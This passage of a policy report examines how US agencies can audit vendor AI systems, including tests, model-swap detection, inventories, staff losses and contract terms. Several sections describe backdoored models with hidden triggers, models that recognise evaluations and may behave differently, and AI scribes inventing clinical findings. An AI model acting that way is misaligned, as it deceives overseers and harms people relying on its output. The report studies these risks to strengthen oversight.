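- **Differences between groups.** The auditor estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, using 1,650 small models. For all but the smallest auditors, more queries (up to 100 per estimate) cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to the models' internal layers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a fact about outputs, so an auditor mainly needs enough of them.
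- **Swapped answers.** The developer sometimes reported the model's answer to a different input, chosen to look plausible. An auditor that saw only the predictions scored about 0.50 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, however many queries it had. It did better only when it could see the model's raw scores or internal layers.
- **Lies by language models.** The auditor judged whether replies from four large models were lies. With 3,000 labeled transcripts and no view of the internals, it scored 0.90. With 100 transcripts and one internal layer, it scored 0.92, and with 3,000 transcripts and one layer, 0.98. But on kinds of lies that it had not trained on, it averaged only 0.67, even with full access.

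The models in the first two tasks were tiny, with five input features each, so the exact figures won't carry over to a language model that reads medical records. But the results suggest that an agency worried about unequal error rates should pay for labeled claims before it negotiates for weights. The result on swapped answers points to a risk in vendor-run tests. An agency that receives only a file of outputs may have no way to tell whether they came from the inputs it supplied.

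Goyal and colleagues also cite an experiment in which one team had a model's weights and training data and another could only query the model. Only the first team discovered an objective that the model's developers had hidden in it. Outside evaluators can often only query a model, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

### What queries leave open

**Training data.** If a model reproduces a passage word for word, that is strong evidence that the passage was in its training data, but models don't always reproduce passages they were trained on. Asking a model about itself is also unreliable. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked several models about technical details such as their size and got reliable answers less than 5% of the time. The benefits agency therefore can't use queries to write the summary of training data that its impact assessment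 requires.

**Hidden triggers.** Someone with access to training can give a model a backdoor, which makes it behave differently when the input contains a particular cue. For example, the disability assistant might suggest approval whenever a form carries a certain clinic's reference number. The agency could test 30,000 ordinary claims without finding this if none came from that clinic. Inspection gives experts better ways to search for backdoors, but Casper and colleagues describe some of the most relevant methods as still under research, so finding no backdoor wouldn't prove that the model has none.

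The assistant might also be able to explain a suggested denial, but according to Casper and colleagues, the reasons language models give for their decisions tend not to match how the models reached them. If the agency removes a specialist's report from the file, runs the file again and gets a different suggestion, it knows that the report mattered in that case, but not what general rule the model follows, if any. Experts with inspection access can study the model's internal workings, but their methods are imperfect too. The agency would do better to make examiners write their own reasons for each decision and take responsibility for them.

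An error rate applies only to claims like those in the sample. If the agency introduces a new form or starts to receive claims about a new illness, the old rate may no longer hold. Without further assumptions, a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about untested inputs. For an ordinary error rate, the agency needs the fairly mild assumption that next month's claims will resemble last month's, but no sample is large enough to prove that the assistant will never do a particular thing.

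Records from the product can fill some of these gaps even if nobody inspects the model. An organization that deploys someone else's model typically has its logs, prompts and settings, according to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026). In the disability case, the integrator may hold them. With those logs, the agency could see which pages the search component sent to the model and discover that handwritten notes were already missing when the file reached it.

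### Whether the vendor supplies the promised model

The agency's test results are useful only if examiners get the same model that the agency tested. A company that hosts models can save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model, or to a compressed version that stores the weights less precisely.

Model swaps do happen in some markets. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied unofficial resellers that offer access to well-known models, often in countries where the developers don't sell. They tested 24 services from three resellers by comparing each one's outputs with the known patterns of different models. Eleven failed the check, and another three differed substantially from the official version. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers, which shows how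 badly a swap could affect a tool that reads medical records. The study excluded documented sales channels such as Microsoft's Azure, so it doesn't indicate how often federal vendors swap models.

Compressed versions of a model are harder to detect than entirely different models. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to distinguish the outputs of four models from those of their compressed versions, and accuracy stayed near 50%, no better than guessing. The same kind of classifier had earlier distinguished different models about 98% of the time.

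Testers do better if they have an authentic copy of the model to compare with. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposed one such comparison. A newer method, *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, measures how surprising each response would be if the promised model had written it. It adjusts for settings that honest hosts often change, such as the amount of randomness, then counts the responses that still look unusually surprising.

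The company tested *API-TAIL* in 16 combinations of models and settings in which the host secretly replaced 10% of responses. With 200 requests, *API-TAIL* detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 combinations. It wrongly flagged each of 26 honest hosts less than 7% of the time. But in one setting it never detected a 10% swap to an earlier version of the same model, even with 400 requests.

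*API-TAIL* requires the promised model's weights, so an agency could use it only for an open-weight model. For a closed model bought through a reseller, the agency could compare the reseller's outputs with those from the developer's own service, as Zhang and colleagues did. If the developer itself hosts a compressed version, there may be no independent copy to compare with. Cai and colleagues suggest secure hardware that can prove which model it is running, but the host would have to adopt it.

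### Whether the model has changed since the last test

An agency may not need to identify the model if it can tell that the model has changed. Researchers have found cheap ways to detect changes, although they work best when the agency can query the model directly rather than through an integrator's product.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment before it produces one, and some services return the highest of these probabilities along with the text. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to 189 model services every hour and watched for lasting shifts in the probabilities. Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes, none of them in OpenAI's 19 services and two in the four services on Azure. They had no independent record of when models changed, and none of the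 companies they contacted confirmed a change. Only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned the probabilities.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the text a model returns. It looks for short prompts for which two different first words are almost equally likely. At the lowest randomness setting, most prompts always get the same answer, but these sometimes get one word and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, so that only one of the two words still appears.

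Researchers monitored 53 services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public change log confirmed one of them: the host had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents per service per year. Without such checks, serious faults can go unnoticed. In 2025, software bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's responses for weeks before anyone detected them, and at the peak they affected 16% of requests to one model.

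The benefits agency might not be able to use either method on its assistant, because the product may accept only claim files and not one-letter prompts. The integrator could run the checks, or the agency could if it had its own account with the model's host. Detecting a change also doesn't show whether the summaries got worse, so the agency could rerun its labeled claims whenever cheap monitoring detects one. Each rerun would cost much less than the original test because the agency could reuse the answer key.

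### Models that recognize tests

A model might also behave well in a test because it recognizes that it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. In each commercial family, the newest model did best. The study measured whether models can spot a test when asked, not whether they behave differently when they do.

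The evidence is mixed on whether models act differently when they think they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers strengthened or weakened a model's impression that it was in a test. In some, the model's safety-related behavior changed, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. In another, adding or removing thoughts about being tested from a model's written reasoning had at most a small effect on its answers.

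Models don't often mention being tested when a task looks ordinary. In one set of experiments, 11 of 15 models treated the task as a test in less than 5% of their written reasoning, according to *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026). But written reasoning may not show everything a model has recognized. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that six models all distinguished test prompts from real ones in their internal activity. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model had significant awareness of tests that was "not always verbalized".

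The possibility that a model behaves differently when tested probably matters little for the disability assistant. The agency's test files are real claims in the usual format, so they contain few clues of a test. An omitted diagnosis is also more likely to be a mistake than something the model would do only outside tests. The agency can reduce the risk further by mixing closed claims into the normal workload instead of submitting them in one batch. Mixing would also make it harder for a dishonest vendor to spot test queries and send them to a better model, a tactic that Cai and colleagues consider realistic.

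Test recognition matters much more for a developer's claims about the model itself, such as that it won't deceive users or sabotage work. Developers often support these claims with staged scenarios, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently in real use. One outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognize the test, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). Researchers have made one test-aware model behave as it would with real users by adjusting its internal activity, but an agency with only query access can't do that. The agency should rely less on such claims in a system card than on its own error counts.

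### Test data that the vendor has seen

An agency that can only query a model sends the vendor a copy of every file it tests, which makes it harder to follow OMB's advice in M-25-21 to keep test data out of training.

A test can also become too easy even if no one trains the model on it. Suppose the agency reports the failed summaries and the integrator rewrites the system prompt until those files pass. The integrator has done what the agency asked, but the new score no longer predicts how the assistant will do on claims it hasn't seen.

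The agency can check for this by holding back some labeled claims or by labeling new ones. Claims that arrived after the developer finished training the model can't have been in its training data. If the assistant omits findings in 2% of the old test files and 6% of the new ones, the agency would need about 370 files in each set to be reasonably confident of detecting the difference. It should also make sure both sets have a similar mix of conditions, since the older claims might be easier. Labeling new files costs as much as labeling the first ones, so the agency could replace part of the set each year and reuse the rest.

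### Which vendor claims an agency can check

The table below lists claims a vendor might make about the disability assistant. "Not reliably checkable today" means that even experts with inspection access probably couldn't tell whether the claim is true.

| Vendor's claim | Can the agency check it? | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant omits important findings in at most 5% of summaries. | Checkable by query | A few hundred labeled claims, if the true rate is well above or below 5% |
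| Serious errors occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 claims. | Checkable by query, at high cost | About 3,000 labeled claims without a single serious error |
| The assistant is equally accurate for two groups. | Checkable by query, at high cost | About 2,200 labeled claims per group to detect a gap between 5% and 7% |
| The same file always gets the same suggestion. | Checkable by query, for a sample of files | Repeated submissions, with no labels |
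| The reseller supplies the named model and not a different one. | Checkable by query | Direct access to the model, and an authentic version to compare with |
| The model has not changed since the last test. | Checkable by query, though small changes may escape notice | Monitoring with short prompts, or regular reruns of old claims |
| The developer hosts the full version of its closed model, not a compressed one. | Only with inspection access | The weights or the developer's hosting records |
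| The training data did not include certain case files. | Only with inspection access | The training data and records of how the developer collected it |
| The published test score came from the vendor's only run. | Only with inspection access | The vendor's internal test records |
| The model has no hidden triggers. | Not reliably checkable today | Inspection helps experts search, but they can still miss one |
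| The explanation on the screen is the model's real reason. | Not reliably checkable today | Changing the file shows what affects the output, not how the model reasons |
| The model will never deceive its users. | Not reliably checkable today | Tests can find deception but can't rule it out, and the model may recognize them |

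## Whether agencies have the staff, and what they have done so far

Even tests that need only query access take a lot of staff time. A December 2020 executive order first required agencies to list the AI they use, and since 2024 they have also had to report which of the minimum practices they have carried out for riskier uses. Their reports and several audits suggest that many uses did not get the full set of checks, and that some agencies lost much of the staff needed for this work.

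### What the inventories record

Agencies list their AI uses each year, and OMB combines the lists. For 2024, the federal CIO Council gave one set of figures in its *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*, and OMB gave higher ones five weeks later in its *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory*.

| Date of figures | Uses reported | Rights-impacting, safety-impacting or high-impact | Share |
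|---|---|---|---|
| 16 December 2024 | 1,757 | 227 | 13% |
| 23 January 2025 | 2,133 | 351 | 16% |
| 14 April 2026 (for 2025) | 3,611 | 445 | 12% |

The total for 2025 comes from Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), and the high-impact count comes from Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Government Executive and Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) both reported growth of 105% in a year, but they started from the December figure. Growth from the January figure was 69%. NASA accounts for more than a quarter of that increase. Its count rose from 18 uses to 425, mostly because it began to list research projects it had previously left out, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

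The inventories omit the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. They also omit much ordinary office software, because OMB let agencies certify that they use common commercial AI products without listing each use, unless the use is high-impact. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said more than three quarters of the large agencies had given at least 10,000 employees a major chatbot such as ChatGPT or Copilot. Many of those chatbots may have no individual entry in the inventories.

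No reliable public count shows how many high-impact uses depend on vendors. Most entries for 2025 don't say who developed the system. Brookings found that contractors had a part in about 63% of the roughly 1,600 that do, and in 72% of those in full deployment. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings report, thought agencies might be able to build prototypes themselves but need vendors to put them into service.

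The evidence on completed checks is even more limited. For 2024, the CIO Council's *AI in Action* (2024) said agencies had finished impact assessments for more than 80% of their rights- or safety-impacting uses and independent evaluations for more than 70%. For 2025, Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information on risk. The Brookings figure would count a use as incomplete even if six practices were complete and only one was blank, so these figures don't show that agencies did worse in 2025. OMB doesn't appear to have published separate government-wide totals for testing, impact assessment and independent review in 2025.

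The Brookings figure may also be out of date. FedScoop reported that the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which has most of the government's high-impact uses, filled in all nine risk fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses around the April deadline. Those 90 are a fifth of all high-impact uses in the inventory, deployed or not. Either Brookings used data from before VA's update, or it treated some of VA's answers as incomplete.

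A filled-in inventory field is weak evidence of how an agency manages risks. Sorelle Friedler, who contributed to the 2024 memorandum, told FedScoop that VA's 2025 inventory gave less detail on its risk management than its previous one. She said VA might be taking as much care as before, but the missing detail gave her "a lot less confidence" that it was.

### Extensions under the 2024 rules

M-24-10 required agencies to carry out the minimum practices by 1 December 2024 or stop using the AI, unless they got an extension or a waiver. Of the 227 uses on the December list, 206 received extensions of up to a year. The CIO Council listed independent evaluation among the practices that agencies most often needed more time for.

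Agencies had completed assessments for eight uses in ten but still had extensions for nine in ten, because a use needed an extension if even one required practice was unfinished. At most 21 of the 227 uses could therefore have met all the requirements on time, and fewer if agencies had obtained waivers for any of those 21.

The extensions would have run out by December 2025. But OMB replaced M-24-10 in April 2025 and set a new deadline of April 2026, so an agency with a full extension got another four months. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology pointed out that agencies had been working on much the same practices since March 2024, and called that "a pretty decent runway even for government agencies."

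### Uses that agencies decided were not high-impact

In the 2025 inventory, agencies listed 110 AI uses that OMB presumes are high-impact but that the agencies determined are not. Wirtschafter told FedScoop that many agencies justified this by saying the AI's output was not the "principal basis" for a decision.

Officials disagree about what "principal basis" means, even within one department. At the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), Immigration and Customs Enforcement marked AI uses as not high-impact when it judged that the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection marked similar uses as high-impact, while noting that the output was not the sole basis for any action.

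Most labels carried over when the rules changed. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses by agency and name across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had flagged as rights- or safety-impacting in 2024, 175 were labeled high-impact in 2025 and 32 were not. The 32 include nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, some of which help FBI field offices sort threats. Another eight uses were not flagged in 2024 but were labeled high-impact in 2025.

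Friedler thought the wording could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She suggested the easier question of whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test would cover many more uses, including some trivial ones, but two offices would be more likely to give the same answer.

### The deadline of 3 April 2026

FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet the deadline and compared some of the replies with the agencies' inventories. As of April 2026, the results were mixed.

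| Agency | What it said | What its inventory showed |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | All high-impact uses complied; it had paused or stopped any use that fell short | One high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information |
| Veterans Affairs | It had complied | Risk fields filled in for 90 deployed uses; four others retired or moved back to pre-deployment |
| NASA | Its one high-impact use had proper guardrails | Monitoring procedures unfinished and no completed independent review |
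| State | It had stopped no AI uses | One high-impact pilot retired; no information on appeals for the other two high-impact uses |
| Environmental Protection Agency | It was still confirming the status of its uses | One deployed high-impact use short of the requirements; a records system relabeled as not high-impact |
| Energy | No reply | Two uses of Microsoft's Copilot products relabeled as not high-impact |
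| GSA | It had stopped no uses for non-compliance | No risk levels given |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | No reply | No updated inventory |

The National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses.

The departments without an update include some with the most direct power over people. DHS agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and check their faces against a database. DHS was partly shut down at the time for lack of funding, but Darrell West of Brookings didn't accept that excuse because "people knew this deadline was coming up." Some Justice Department components had said in their public inventory that the required assessments were still in progress, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*.

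Some agencies stopped or withdrew AI uses around the deadline, but they gave few details. Labor paused some uses and NASA said it had removed uses that fell short, but neither named them. VA's four withdrawals took those uses outside the requirements. VA might have found problems with them, or it might only have not finished the paperwork. FedScoop's account doesn't mention any system that an agency stopped because it did badly in a test.

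OMB published the combined inventory on 14 April, eleven days after the deadline. OMB does not appear to have published a list of agencies that complied or announced any consequence for those that did not. To find out whether a particular agency met the deadline, a reader has to check that agency's own inventory, if it has posted one.

FedScoop described only one waiver. The Energy Department's Chief AI Officer waived the independent review for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. The department had classed the tool as not high-impact, so on a plain reading of M-25-21 it didn't need a waiver. In their compliance plans, the Labor Department and a small agency that supervises offenders in Washington, D.C., said they didn't expect to issue any waivers. Langevin found that DHS and GSA didn't disclose whether they had issued any. Agencies have had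 little need for waivers if they can relabel a use, or leave a field marked "in progress", without any visible penalty.

### The loss of AI staff

The Biden administration began a hiring drive for AI specialists after an executive order in October 2023. It expected to hire about 250 people by the summer of 2024 and planned to hire 500 more by September 2025. Agencies posted 318 job listings that mentioned AI skills in 2024, up from 184 in 2021. They posted only 160 listings for full-time roles that explicitly required AI expertise from the start of 2025 until Brookings published its analysis in April 2026.

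The new hires were also among the easiest to dismiss. Federal employees have fewer protections during their probationary period, which lasts up to three years, and many AI specialists were still on probation when the Trump administration began cutting the workforce. Brookings couldn't establish how many of them left. The government pushed out nearly 20,000 technology, data and telecommunications employees in 2025, according to Government Executive's *IRS faces AI skills gaps after pushing tech talent out, watchdog finds* (2026).

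The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, gives the fullest account of one agency's staff losses in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its study of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The IRS's main research and analytics unit lost 63 employees who had worked on AI full-time or part-time, about a tenth of the unit. Most of them had designed, developed or overseen AI projects. The IRS later rehired some of the staff it had dismissed, but moved many of them to other work.

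The team that oversees AI across the IRS lost more than three quarters of its staff, including contractors. Another team, under the chief technology officer, lost half of its people and suspended support for 10 of its 11 AI projects. About 80% of the agency's AI uses involved some contracting, but the purchasing office lost over 40% of its staff between May and June 2025. When Treasury officials demanded justifications for individual contracts, the research unit had trouble answering some questions because the purchasing staff who knew the technical details had left.

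The IRS could not easily replace these people. It was under a hiring freeze, and a government-wide rule allowed only one new employee for every four who left. It had not identified which AI skills it needed or made a plan to fill the gaps. GAO warned that the agency could deploy AI without the resources to ensure that staff used it responsibly. The IRS accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations, and in February 2026 it brought back a panel of tax professionals, data scientists and lawyers to review high-impact uses.

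Turnover has also affected basic record-keeping. The Small Business Administration published its first AI inventory only in March 2026, and its officials couldn't say why there had been none before, citing missing documents and staff who had left (GAO 2026). The IRS had an inventory, but it omitted several AI tools that IRS officials said the agency had contracted for to help build criminal cases. Officials in charge of testing can't test a system for effects on people's rights if they don't know it exists.

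The Trump administration has started its own program, the U.S. Tech Force, which recruits technologists for two years of government service. They could design a good test of the disability assistant. But the assistant may stay in use for a decade, so the agency would need someone else to rerun the test after they left.

### What auditors found in AI purchases

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) covers 13 AI purchases at the Defense Department, DHS, GSA and VA. GAO didn't choose the purchases as a representative sample. It also interviewed officials at those four agencies and the Commerce Department. Officials at all five said they had too little access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers, and all five agencies had trouble deciding how to test AI before and after a purchase.

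VA's Automated Decision Support system, which uses AI to help assess veterans' benefit claims, closely resembles the disability assistant. Officials told GAO that they struggled to set effective criteria for choosing a vendor because they lacked technical expertise. Without that expertise, an agency can ask bidders for accuracy figures but may not know which figures would predict good results on its own claims.

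The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted AI to help communities draft plans for reducing damage from disasters. To meet its deadlines, it bought the AI through an existing contract, which limited the AI-specific terms it could add. Officials said this kept them from requiring the vendor to run tests after the award to improve the planning features.

FEMA staff noticed that another system, which estimated storm and flood damage from aerial images, had trouble telling types of dwellings apart. They also expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They gave the vendor feedback but kept no record of it. FEMA then extended its use of the vendor for another 12 months, and GAO pointed out that other FEMA staff using the same contract might never learn of the model's weaknesses. DHS told GAO in February 2026 that FEMA had since retired both systems.

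VA had also dropped a tool that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts, after evaluating it and finding that it didn't improve on existing tools enough to justify the cost. But VA didn't write down what it had learned, even though it was buying several other AI tools for suicide prevention. None of the four agencies required staff to collect such lessons, so none was ready to contribute to the repository that OMB had told GSA to build. All four agreed to change their policies.

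Contracting officers need some of this knowledge too, since they write the contract terms that determine whether an agency can test. GSA offers AI courses and holds monthly meetings for staff across government. Brookings considered the courses valuable but found that employees had little incentive to take them on top of their normal work. Officials on Maven, a Defense Department project that uses AI to find potential targets in images, held a two-day meeting on data rights with lawyers and contracting staff and still wanted more training afterward. Neither GAO nor Brookings reports how many contracting officers have had any AI training.

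Maven also shows that an agency can learn from its mistakes. The early Maven contracts had no clear performance requirements that officials could hold vendors to. Officials added measures of model performance to later contracts, and they gave several vendors small contracts first so they could test each product before making a large purchase.

### VA's tests of AI scribes

VA has published unusually detailed tests of vendors' ambient scribes, AI products that listen to a medical appointment and draft the clinical note.

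In February 2025, VA tested two ambient scribes at its simulation center before any clinical deployment, as Brunner, Morrissey and colleagues reported in *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties* (2026). Sixteen specialists saw actors playing patients, sometimes with an interpreter or noisy interruptions. Both products recorded each visit and produced a note, which the specialists scored out of 50 for qualities such as accuracy and thoroughness.

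The average score was 36.2. One product averaged 38.3 and the other 33.1, although the specialists often preferred how the lower-scoring product organized its notes when it worked properly. The specialists also found errors that could hurt a patient. The scribes' notes included made-up findings from physical examinations and left out relevant negative answers. One note recorded that a patient had no allergies, although nobody had asked. Neurologists complained that the products stated a diagnosis with too much certainty.

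In a second VA-led study, researchers recorded five simulated primary care visits and had 11 vendors' AI scribes and three human clinicians write notes from each recording. Six raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them, according to NEJM Clinician. The AI notes scored lower on all ten measures of quality, Federal Practitioner reported. In a case of acute back pain, the human notes averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3. The gaps were wider when there was background noise or the speakers wore masks.

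Neither study needed a model's weights or training data. The researchers controlled the recordings and knew what had happened in each visit, so they could check every note for accuracy. The benefits agency could copy most of the second design by giving the same closed claims to its assistant and to several examiners, then asking other examiners to grade the summaries blind. The human comparison is valuable because people omit findings too, so a 5% omission rate could be better or worse than the agency's current rate.

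The studies have limits. Five visits are enough to reveal a large gap but far too few to measure rare errors. Neither study scored the notes after correction, which clinicians are supposed to do before a draft enters the record. Vendors have also probably improved their products a good deal since. But correction may help less than hoped. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University told Federal Practitioner that omissions are by far the most common error and are harder to spot than invented details because the rest of the note still reads well.

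The researchers also wrote that they couldn't interpret the results for specific vendors "given contractual limitations". Another agency choosing a scribe can therefore learn from the study that these products need careful checking, but not which of the 11 to avoid.

### Chat tools in VA clinics

VA took much less care with two general-purpose chat tools built on large language models. Staff can use both VA GPT, which the department created, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat for work with patient information. The VA Office of Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, first warned of a risk to patients in *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in January. It published its full findings in June in *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026).

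VA had no way to measure how often clinicians used the tools for patient care, but the inspectors found signs that the practice was popular. Nearly 11,000 people were active in a VA GPT discussion group over 90 days. Staff had also built an application for sharing prompts, and 79 of its 135 prompts were clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes and 17 for summarizing patient information.

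VA had classed its ambient scribe as high-impact, so the scribe had to have testing before deployment, an impact assessment and monitoring. VA required none of these for the chat tools because it had not classed them as high-impact, even though most of the clinical prompts did much the same job as the scribe. For example, a clinician could paste a transcript into Copilot Chat and get a draft note.

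VA's AI leaders compared the chat tools to a search engine and stressed that users were responsible for how they used them. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text that can go straight into a medical record. They cited a study of AI-written clinical notes in which the system left out 3.5% of the sentences with relevant clinical information, and 17% of those omissions were major. At those rates, a summary of a record with 200 relevant sentences would contain about one major omission. The study didn't test VA's tools, and nobody at VA had measured their omission rates.

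VA would have had trouble noticing any harm from its AI tools. Its staff file about 180,000 reports of errors and near misses each year in a patient safety system. The inspectors searched the system for any mention of AI and found none. AI could still have caused errors that the search missed, because the form had no category for AI and medical records carried no label to show that AI had drafted them. VA's patient safety center asked for an AI category in 2025 but had not received a decision. The teams that introduced the AI tools had not coordinated with the center.

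One AI leader told the inspectors that the guidance was to minimize bureaucratic oversight and "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level." The inspectors acknowledged that this fit M-25-21, which tells agencies to remove needless barriers. But the memorandum also requires precautions proportionate to the risk, and they thought VA had neglected that requirement.

The inspectors used Copilot Chat themselves to go through interview transcripts and documents for the review. They checked its output against the originals and concluded that their use wasn't high-impact, because AI was not the principal basis for their decisions. A VA clinician who carefully checks every draft note could say the same, but VA had no evidence about how many clinicians checked their notes this way.

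VA's health leadership agreed with two of the three recommendations and accepted the third in principle. It promised guidance that will require performance tests, impact assessments and monitoring for clinical uses of chat tools, and will set penalties for misuse. The target date is April 2027, fifteen months after the first warning. VA began involving its patient safety center sooner, and the center is working to add AI to the error-reporting system.

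### Too few experts, too little access or too little incentive

Agencies may have done so little testing because they lack experts, lack access to vendors' systems, or have little to gain from testing thoroughly. Evidence supports all three explanations, but each explains different failures.

A lack of incentive best explains the checks that agencies never started. VA has clinicians, researchers and a simulation center, and it had already tested AI scribes that do similar work. Its staff could query the chat tools as often as they liked, but VA didn't test them for clinical use because its leaders did not consider the tests necessary. NASA could have appointed an independent reviewer for its single high-impact use without a machine-learning expert, and the State Department could have described an appeals process without a vendor's permission.

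Agencies also have an incentive to read "high-impact" narrowly. An agency that relabels a use avoids all seven practices, and OMB has announced no penalty for mislabeling. Still, some of the new labels are probably right. For example, staff at a national laboratory may use Copilot mainly for emails and meeting notes. Agencies also kept the label on 85% of the matched uses that carried it in 2024, so they probably did not set out to avoid the rules altogether.

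The shortage of experts explains poor purchases and weak tests better than it explains the extensions of 2024. VA's benefits officials wanted good criteria for choosing a vendor but didn't know how to write them. The IRS lost people who had been doing the work, so unwillingness among its AI staff was plainly not the problem. But the staff cuts of 2025 can't explain the 2024 extensions, because agencies asked for more time on 206 of 227 uses while the government was still hiring AI specialists. Officials may also find it easier to tell an auditor that they need more staff than to admit that testing was a low priority.

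Lack of access is the obstacle with the least evidence behind it. Because of contracts, FEMA couldn't require its vendor to run tests, and VA's researchers couldn't report results by vendor. Neither agency said it needed a model's weights. None of the agencies in FedScoop's account of the April deadline blamed a vendor for a missing test or assessment. But an agency that never tries to test a system won't find out what its vendor would refuse, so access could become a larger obstacle as agencies begin to test more.

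## What contracts let agencies see and test

OMB's memoranda don't bind vendors, so an agency can insist only on the access its contract provides. FEMA, for example, bought AI through an existing contract and then couldn't require the vendor to run tests. The benefits agency could face the same problem if it bought the disability assistant on the reseller's standard terms. Its examiners could use the product, but the reseller might have no duty to explain the model, accept automated test queries or warn the agency before the model changed.

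### OMB's purchasing terms

M-24-18, OMB's purchasing memorandum of September 2024, suggested that agencies seek records of a model's training. The benefits agency could use such records to help write the training-data summary in its impact assessment, since it can't write that summary by querying the model. But agencies didn't have to ask for the records, and OMB replaced the memo after about six months, so it probably shaped few contracts.

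The replacement, M-25-22, is firmer about testing than about disclosure:

| Term | Status in M-25-22 |
|---|---|
| Test the systems that bidders offer | Required, to the greatest extent practicable |
| A contract right to evaluate the system regularly | Required |
| Data defined by the agency for its independent evaluations | Required |
| Close monitoring of any tests the vendor runs | Required if the agency allows such tests |
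| Vendor test results that others can verify or reproduce | Required, if practicable |
| Enough information from the vendor for the impact assessment | Recommended |
| Performance-based contracts | Strongly encouraged |

OMB also asks agencies to arrange for notice before a vendor adds new AI features to a product.

Contracts are weakest at securing the information an agency needs for its impact assessment. The agency must complete the assessment, but OMB only recommends the contract term that would require the vendor to help. If the benefits agency leaves the term out, it must still complete the assessment and has to rely on the reseller to help voluntarily.

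Contracts also need to define the right to evaluate in more detail than OMB supplies. If a contract says only that the agency may evaluate the assistant every quarter, the reseller could argue that the examiners' ordinary screen is enough. If it takes five minutes to upload a file and save the summary, a test of 500 claims would take about 42 hours, not counting the time to check the summaries. With an automated connection, a script could submit the same files in an afternoon. The agency would do better to specify the connection, the number of test queries and who pays for them.

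### Two levels of disclosure in M-26-04

M-26-04, the December 2025 memorandum on LLMs, has two levels of disclosure. Agencies must request the first level, mostly standard documents such as the system card, for every LLM they buy under the memo. The second level is optional and covers details such as the vendor's bias tests and other companies' changes to the model.

The second level would be more useful for the disability assistant because it can reveal what the integrator added. An agency also has more influence if it asks before choosing a vendor than if it asks after signing.

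But OMB designed both levels to show whether a model is truthful and politically neutral, and they don't cover everything in the minimum practices. The benefits agency could collect every document on the list and learn how the developer tested the model on political questions, yet still have no evidence about omitted diagnoses.

Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) lists exceptions to the memo for national security systems, open-source models and models that contractors use incidentally for administrative work. Agencies can often download open-source models, but that exception still leaves a gap because a model's weights don't show what data it was trained on.

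### Three versions of GSA's clause

GSA went further than OMB by drafting language that contracting officers could put straight into contracts. Its first draft, published in March as *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have turned a term that OMB only recommended into an obligation. On request, a contractor would have had to supply documents on how the system makes decisions, its known biases and limitations, and its performance. The contractor would also have had to supply any other information the government needed "to complete an AI Impact Assessment required by OMB M-25-21".

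GSA asked only for "existing commercial documentation or disclosures", so the contractor could argue that it didn't have to write anything new. If the developer had published one vague sentence about its training data, the reseller might have complied by forwarding that sentence.

A second draft appeared in the Federal Register on 17 June, in GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), with comments due by 3 August. GSA then issued the final text in memorandum RGO-2026-01, which it updated on 28 September. The fullest accounts of the final text are Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) and the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Zava's *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (2026) adds a point about replacement models.

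| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
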